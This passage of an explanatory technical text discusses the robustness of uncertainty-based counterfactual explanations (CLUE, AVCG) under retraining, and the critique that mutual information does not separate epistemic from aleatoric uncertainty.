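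Across ten datasets, Zhu and colleagues found that inputs with higher aleatoric uncertainty tended to have more stable counterfactuals. They compared inputs within a dataset, whereas Christodoulou and Sun made the whole model more uncertain, so the seemingly opposite findings are about different things. An input with high aleatoric uncertainty is probably close to the decision boundary, so a short change is enough to cross it and the counterfactual has less room to vary.

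One defence is to look for a counterfactual that works for many plausible models at once, as the generator AVCG does. Duell and colleagues tested this by retraining the classifier five times and counting how often the retrained classifiers still assigned the old counterfactuals to the intended class. For AVCG, the figure was at least 99.6% on all four datasets. For Schut's method, it was 99.7% on heart disease, 95.1% on incomes, 77.3% on spam and 66.2% on breast tumours. AVCG took about a millisecond per counterfactual, compared with 44 to 96 milliseconds for Schut's method.

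The main results do not include the counterfactual's distance from the original. A generator could do very well on retrained models by giving everyone the same typical member of the target class, but this would explain little because it ignores the details of the original. AVCG may be doing this on the income data, where its implausibility score hardly varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.05 compared with 3.2 for Schut's method.

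Duell and colleagues also prove a simple bound that applies to CLUE. If the average probability of a class over the networks is $\bar p$, then the share of networks that give it at least $\gamma$ is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\bar p}{1-\gamma}.$$

If a CLUE's average probability for a class is 0.95, at least 90% of the BNN's networks must give that class a probability of at least 0.5. A newly trained network has at least a 90% chance of doing the same if it is like a random draw from the BNN. It is reasonable to hope for that similarity when only the random seed changes, but much less so when the data change.

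### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Any method that splits entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts uses mutual information to measure the epistemic part. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics but argue that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

They compare two states of belief about the probability of a class. In the first, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which is a common way to represent knowing nothing. In the second, the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with equal chances. The second state contains much more knowledge, since it rules out everything in between. The entropies, converted to nats, are:

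| Belief about the probability | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The formula therefore attributes 72% of the uncertainty of a model that has learned nothing to noise in the data. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond the formula. A model can only estimate the noise from what it has learned so far, so the aleatoric part depends on the epistemic part. This makes it hard to justify adding the two as if they were separate quantities.

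Their experiments on images support this. They trained deep ensembles and another kind of approximate BNN on between 1% and 100% of two datasets. The estimated aleatoric entropy fell as the training set grew in three of the four cases, although the noise in the data stayed the same. When they reduced the images to a few pixels, epistemic entropy mostly stayed very low even as accuracy collapsed. On shapes unlike anything in the training data, almost only epistemic entropy rose for one kind of model, while both parts rose for the other. Total entropy still behaved fairly sensibly, even though the two kinds of model split it differently.

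This is somewhat reassuring for CLUE in its usual form, which lowers total entropy. A version that lowers only the epistemic part is more likely to mislead. Moving an input from the second state of belief in the table to the first would cut its epistemic entropy by 72%, so the search would favor the move even though the model has less information about the new input. Total entropy is the same in both states, so it also fails to show this difference.

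The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also affects what a user does with a CLUE. When the training set is small, uncertainty that appears aleatoric may partly come from a lack of data, so a user could wrongly conclude that more data of the same kind will not help. A developer can test this by retraining on half the data. If the aleatoric entropy of the same inputs is clearly higher with the smaller set, part of it came from having too little data, and adding to the full set may well reduce it further.

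There is a good case for using mutual information to choose which example to label next, the purpose for which it was introduced to machine learning, as Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge. A single label settles whether the probability is 0 or 1 in the second state of belief, but it settles very little in the first, where there is more to learn. A data scientist who uses CLUEs to decide where to collect a few more labels therefore has reason to look at mutual information, but it can underrate a region where the model needs hundreds of labels.

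Researchers still use the measure despite the critique. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) cites the objection but describes the entropy-based approach as arguably the most common one. Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the critique, also wrote the 2025 paper with Sokol and Thies, which uses the same decomposition for its constraints on plausibility and discriminativeness.
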